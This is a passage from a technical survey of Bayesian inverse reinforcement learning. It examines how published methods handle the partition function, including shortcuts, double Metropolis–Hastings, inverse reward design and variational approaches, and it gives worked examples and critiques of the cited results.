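Murray and colleagues prefer the name "partition function" because "normalising constant" hides the dependence on θ. Ramachandran and Amir's paper on Bayesian IRL is an example of how this can cause confusion. They write a normaliser Zᵢ for each action, combine the Zᵢ into a single Z, and fold that into another constant, Z′, when they form the posterior. They then say that Z′ is not a problem because sampling needs only ratios.

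That argument works for P(D). It also works for the environment's transition probabilities, which Bajgar, Abate and colleagues and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) drop for the same reason. It works for the Zᵢ only if their product is the same for every candidate reward, which is generally not the case, because each Zᵢ is a sum of exp(βQ*) over the actions in a state, and Q* changes with the reward.

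For example, suppose γ = 0.9, β = 1 and the learner adds 0.1 to the reward of every state. Every Q-value rises by 1, so the choice probabilities stay the same. Without the Zᵢ, however, ten observed actions make the new reward e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as probable as the old one. Under a uniform prior, the sampler would drift towards the highest rewards the prior allows.

Ramachandran and Amir's proof that their sampler converges quickly also leaves out the Zᵢ. The result would still hold if they were included, because it assumes rewards so small that the likelihood hardly varies. It is unclear from the paper whether the experiments included the Zᵢ. Later papers are more explicit. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2011) write the sum over actions in the denominator at every step. They seek the single most probable reward, which requires the Zᵢ but not P(D).

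### Ignoring, sampling or maximising

When the alternatives are whole trajectories, Z can be intractable even when it is written correctly. In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey (2023) group the usual shortcuts in robotics into three types: ignoring Z, estimating it from random trajectories, and replacing it with its largest term.

In one example, a robot learns whether to carry a cup horizontally (angle s = 0) or vertically (s = π/2). The reward is −5(s + 1) if the person wants it horizontal and −(π/2 − s) if they want it vertical. Suppose the person holds the cup horizontally, β = 1, and the two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand.

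| Treatment of Z | Belief that the person wants it horizontal |
|---|---|
| Exact integral | 95% |
| Largest term only | 83% |
| Ignored | 3% |

Ignoring Z fails because the first reward function gives every angle a low reward. Its highest reward is −5, while the lowest reward under the other hypothesis is −1.57. In the earlier coffee calculation, ignoring Z gives "wants no spill" a probability of about 0.25%, whichever choice set the learner assumes.

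Hoegerman and Losey prove that ignoring Z is safe when it is the same for every θ. They add that, for linear rewards with weight vectors of length one, this happens if and only if the possible feature vectors form a sphere centred at zero. That condition isn't quite right, because an evenly filled ball also works, and a sphere doesn't work if more trajectories fall on one side than the other. The features need to be spread evenly in all directions around zero.

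The coffee example meets this requirement if the learner measures each spill from the midpoint of the choice set. Z is then equal for the two hypotheses, and ignoring it gives the correct 73%, 50% and 12%. But the learner has to know the choice set to find its midpoint.

Sampling replaces Z with the average of exp(β r) over random trajectories. The volume of the trajectory space is the same for every θ, so it cancels in the posterior. But an error in the estimate of Z affects the likelihood more as the number of demonstrations grows. If the estimate of Z(θ) is 10% too low, 20 demonstrations inflate the likelihood of θ by a factor of (1/0.9)²⁰ ≈ 8. Drawing a new sample at every step generally makes the MCMC chain converge to the wrong distribution. Reusing one sample gives a stable posterior, but it is the posterior for a model whose choice set is that sample.

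Kuderer and colleagues used the maximum shortcut to learn driving styles. Some older methods use it implicitly. For example, Choi and Kim show that an early IRL algorithm by Ng and Russell finds the most probable reward under a likelihood based on the demonstrated value minus the best possible value.

This shortcut ignores how many good alternatives there are. Suppose a demonstration is the only optimal trajectory under one reward and one of ten optimal trajectories under another. For a large β, the true likelihoods are about 1 and 0.1, so with equal priors the first reward has a posterior probability of about 91%. The shortcut sets both likelihoods to 1, which leaves that probability at 50%.

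Hoegerman and Losey prove that the shortcut's error vanishes as β grows if each reward has a single best trajectory. Their proof replaces the continuum of trajectories with a finite sample, and the result can fail without that step. Suppose two rewards have the same best trajectory, but the second penalises squared deviations four times as heavily. The second reward's peak is half as wide, so a perfect demonstration is twice as likely under it. Raising β narrows both peaks by the same proportion, so the factor of two remains, but the shortcut treats the rewards as equally likely. In Hoegerman and Losey's tests on the cup example, estimating Z from ten samples was more accurate at low β, and using the maximum was more accurate at high β.

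### Exchanging real and simulated demonstrations

Murray and colleagues' exchange algorithm samples from the exact posterior without computing Z. For one demonstration c, each step works as follows:

1. Propose a reward θ′ near the current θ.
2. Simulate a demonstration w from the Boltzmann model with reward θ′.
3. Calculate a = [P(θ′) / P(θ)] × exp(β[r_θ′(c) + r_θ(w) − r_θ(c) − r_θ′(w)]).
4. Move to θ′ with probability min(1, a), and discard w.

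The ratio compares two explanations of the data. In one, θ produced the real demonstration and θ′ the simulated one, and in the other, θ′ produced the real demonstration and θ the simulated one. The probability of the data under each explanation has Z(θ) × Z(θ′) in its denominator, so the partition functions cancel. Equivalently, exp(β[r_θ(w) − r_θ′(w)]) is a one-sample estimate of Z(θ) / Z(θ′). The estimate is noisy, but Murray and colleagues prove that the chain still has the correct posterior as its long-run distribution.

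With a linear reward and a flat prior, the acceptance rule becomes

log a = β(θ′ − θ) · [Φ(c) − Φ(w)]

The sampler therefore favours increasing the weight on features that the real demonstration has more of than the simulated one. This difference in features is a one-sample version of the earlier gradient.

In the coffee example with five spill levels, the algorithm accepts a proposed move from "wants no spill" to "wants spill" 45.0% of the time and the reverse move 6.1% of the time. In the long run, it therefore spends 6.1 / (6.1 + 45.0) = 12% of its steps at "wants no spill", which matches the correct posterior probability.

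The noise slows the sampler down. With the true Z, it would accept these moves 100% and 13.5% of the time and change hypothesis more than twice as often. Murray and colleagues found that the slowdown disappears for small steps, because θ and θ′ then give w almost the same reward.

The algorithm needs an exact draw from the Boltzmann model. On a road network, dynamic programming can produce one, but it also computes Z. For a robot arm, neither an exact draw nor Z is usually available. *Evidence and Bayes factor estimation for Gibbs random fields* (2013) describes the practical alternative of running a second Markov chain for a long time and using its final state as an approximate draw.

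Hoegerman and Losey apply this idea, called double Metropolis–Hastings, to robot learning. The inner chain starts at a demonstration and repeatedly proposes a small change to the trajectory. It accepts each proposal with probability min(1, exp(β ΔR)), where ΔR is the resulting change in reward under θ′. No partition function appears because θ′ stays fixed throughout the inner chain.

If the inner chain is too short, w stays close to the demonstration. In the extreme case where w = c, every reward term in a cancels and the learner gets back its prior. Small changes may also fail to carry the chain to a good route on the other side of an obstacle.

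Another problem arises with several demonstrations. Murray and colleagues' method simulates a replacement for the whole dataset, but Hoegerman and Losey's published algorithm for independent demonstrations simulates one trajectory and counts it N times. Because the algorithm drew that trajectory only once, the partition functions no longer cancel correctly. In the coffee example, three identical demonstrations should reduce the belief in "wants no spill" to 0.2%. Reusing one exact draw gives 11%, and more demonstrations of the same kind barely change that figure.

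### Tests of double Metropolis–Hastings

Hoegerman and Losey compared their method with the three shortcuts on simulated robot tasks: pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee. For each task, 100 simulated people gave three demonstrations each, with β set to 5 or 25. Double Metropolis–Hastings had the lowest average error in the inferred weights in every condition, and ignoring Z had the highest.

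For pushing with β = 5, the paired tests gave t(99) = 7.8 against ignoring Z, 3.0 against sampling and 3.7 against the maximum. Dividing by the square root of 100 gives average improvements of 0.78, 0.30 and 0.37 standard deviations. The advantage is therefore large over ignoring Z but modest over the other two shortcuts. The error measure compares only the average inferred weights with the true ones, so it would not reveal a posterior that is too wide.

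In a user study, ten people physically corrected a robot arm in three tasks. They first watched the motion they were supposed to teach, so the researchers knew the intended reward. Each learner had two versions, one that treated the corrections as independent and one that treated them as a connected sequence, in which each correction tends to stay close to the previous trajectory. The second version's choice set contains whole sequences of corrections.

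Treating the corrections as connected reduced the error (F(1, 29) = 10.1). The paper reports p < 0.001 for this result, but this F statistic corresponds to p ≈ 0.004. Among the learners that treated corrections as connected, double Metropolis–Hastings had lower error and lower regret than each shortcut (p < 0.001). The study supports double Metropolis–Hastings for corrections, but it did not test full demonstrations.

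On the one-dimensional cup example, double Metropolis–Hastings took 20% longer than sampling or maximising for the same number of steps. The slowdown may be greater in larger tasks, where the inner chain needs more steps to move away from the demonstration. The robot also needs an accurate model of its environment to predict the outcome of each simulated trajectory.

### When the choice is a reward function

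Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply the Boltzmann model to people who write reward functions. A designer tests a robot in a training environment and chooses a proxy reward θ̃ that makes it behave well there. The choice set consists of all the proxies the designer could have written:

P(θ̃ | θ) = exp(β θ · φ(θ̃)) / Z̃(θ), where Z̃(θ) = ∫ exp(β θ · φ(θ̃′)) dθ̃′

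Here θ is the true reward, and φ(θ̃) is the average feature vector of the robot's behaviour when it optimises θ̃ in the training environment. Computing each value of φ requires solving a planning problem, so every term of Z̃ takes a lot of computation.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first samples a finite set of proxies and adds up their terms. They found that it helped to include the candidate θ itself as a proxy. This makes sense because a robot that optimises θ should earn close to the highest possible reward under θ, so the sum includes a term near its maximum. (Their printed formula omits the exponential from this term, apparently by mistake.)

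The second approximation replaces Z̃(θ) with [Σ exp(θ · Φ(ξ))]^β, summed over all trajectories ξ. This is maximum entropy IRL applied to β hypothetical demonstrations with average features φ(θ̃). It also enlarges the choice set from behaviour that some proxy could produce to all trajectories.

In the tests, the training environment contained grass and dirt but no lava, and the robot later crossed a map that was 5% lava. Because training had no lava, the lava feature is zero for every proxy and cancels, so the robot remains uncertain about lava's value. A planner that prepares for the worst plausible reward therefore avoids lava. With either approximation, the robot entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally. But the simplest version of this test provides little evidence about the accuracy of Z̃, since dropping Z̃ would also leave the belief about lava unchanged.

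*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate proxy reward for each training environment, and it also estimates the normaliser by sampling. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses a small choice set instead. Its system offers the designer a short list of, say, five proxies, so the exact sum has only five terms. The system plans once for each proxy in a pool of 100 and reuses the results for every candidate reward.

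In simulations, as few as five questions using random short lists led to better behaviour in new environments than one choice from the full set. A short list can force the designer to compare two imperfect behaviours, while a choice from the full set reveals only the favourite. The simulated designers followed the assumed Boltzmann model, so the tests do not show how well people answer such questions.

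### Kernel-density and variational methods

If a learner has demonstrations from earlier tasks with known rewards, it can estimate the likelihood directly. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this. To estimate the probability of an action in a state under reward R, it computes the weighted share of earlier examples that resemble that state-action pair, giving more weight to examples with rewards closer to R. The earlier demonstrations replace an assumed choice set, and the sampler does not have to recompute Q-values.

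Mandyam and colleagues note that their estimate isn't normalised. The missing factor is mostly harmless because it depends on the shape of the kernel and is roughly the same for every reward. Covering the space of rewards is a larger difficulty. On a 5×5 grid with a separate reward for each cell, the method found the goal but gave some other cells incorrect rewards.

They therefore use a few features for larger problems. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, they compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features and used four earlier tasks. With fewer than 1,000 observed actions from the new task, their method generally lost less value than AVRIL, an existing variational method.

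Variational methods fit a simple distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fit a Gaussian distribution over Q-values and derive the rewards from it. Their choice set is the actions in one state, so the partition function is a short sum. But the Q-values are uncertain, and the average of a softmax over Gaussian Q-values has no known closed form. They approximate it by

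P(a | s) ≈ 1 / Σ exp(−β(μₐ − μₐ′) / √(1 + 3β²vₐₐ′/π²)), summed over the actions a′ in s.

Here μₐ is the mean Q-value of action a, and vₐₐ′ is the variance of the difference between two Q-values. Uncertainty shrinks each gap and moves the probabilities closer together. For example, if β = 2 and one of two actions has a mean Q-value 1 higher than the other, its probability is 88% with no uncertainty and 79% when the variance of the difference is 1. With three or more actions, the approximate probabilities may not add to exactly one.

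QVIRL did well on 100 random 8×8 grids with five short demonstrations each. The table compares it with AVRIL and ValueWalk, the earlier sampler. A return of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to optimal.

| Method | True rewards inside the 90% intervals | Return of the policy from the average reward |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 |

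AVRIL is overconfident because it ties its distribution over rewards to a single estimate of the Q-values. QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels, scoring 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for inverse soft Q-learning. The grid and Atari demonstrations came from simulated experts who chose actions by the same softmax that the learner assumed. The accurate intervals on the grids therefore show that the approximation works when the choice model is correct, but they don't show that it would work for human demonstrators.
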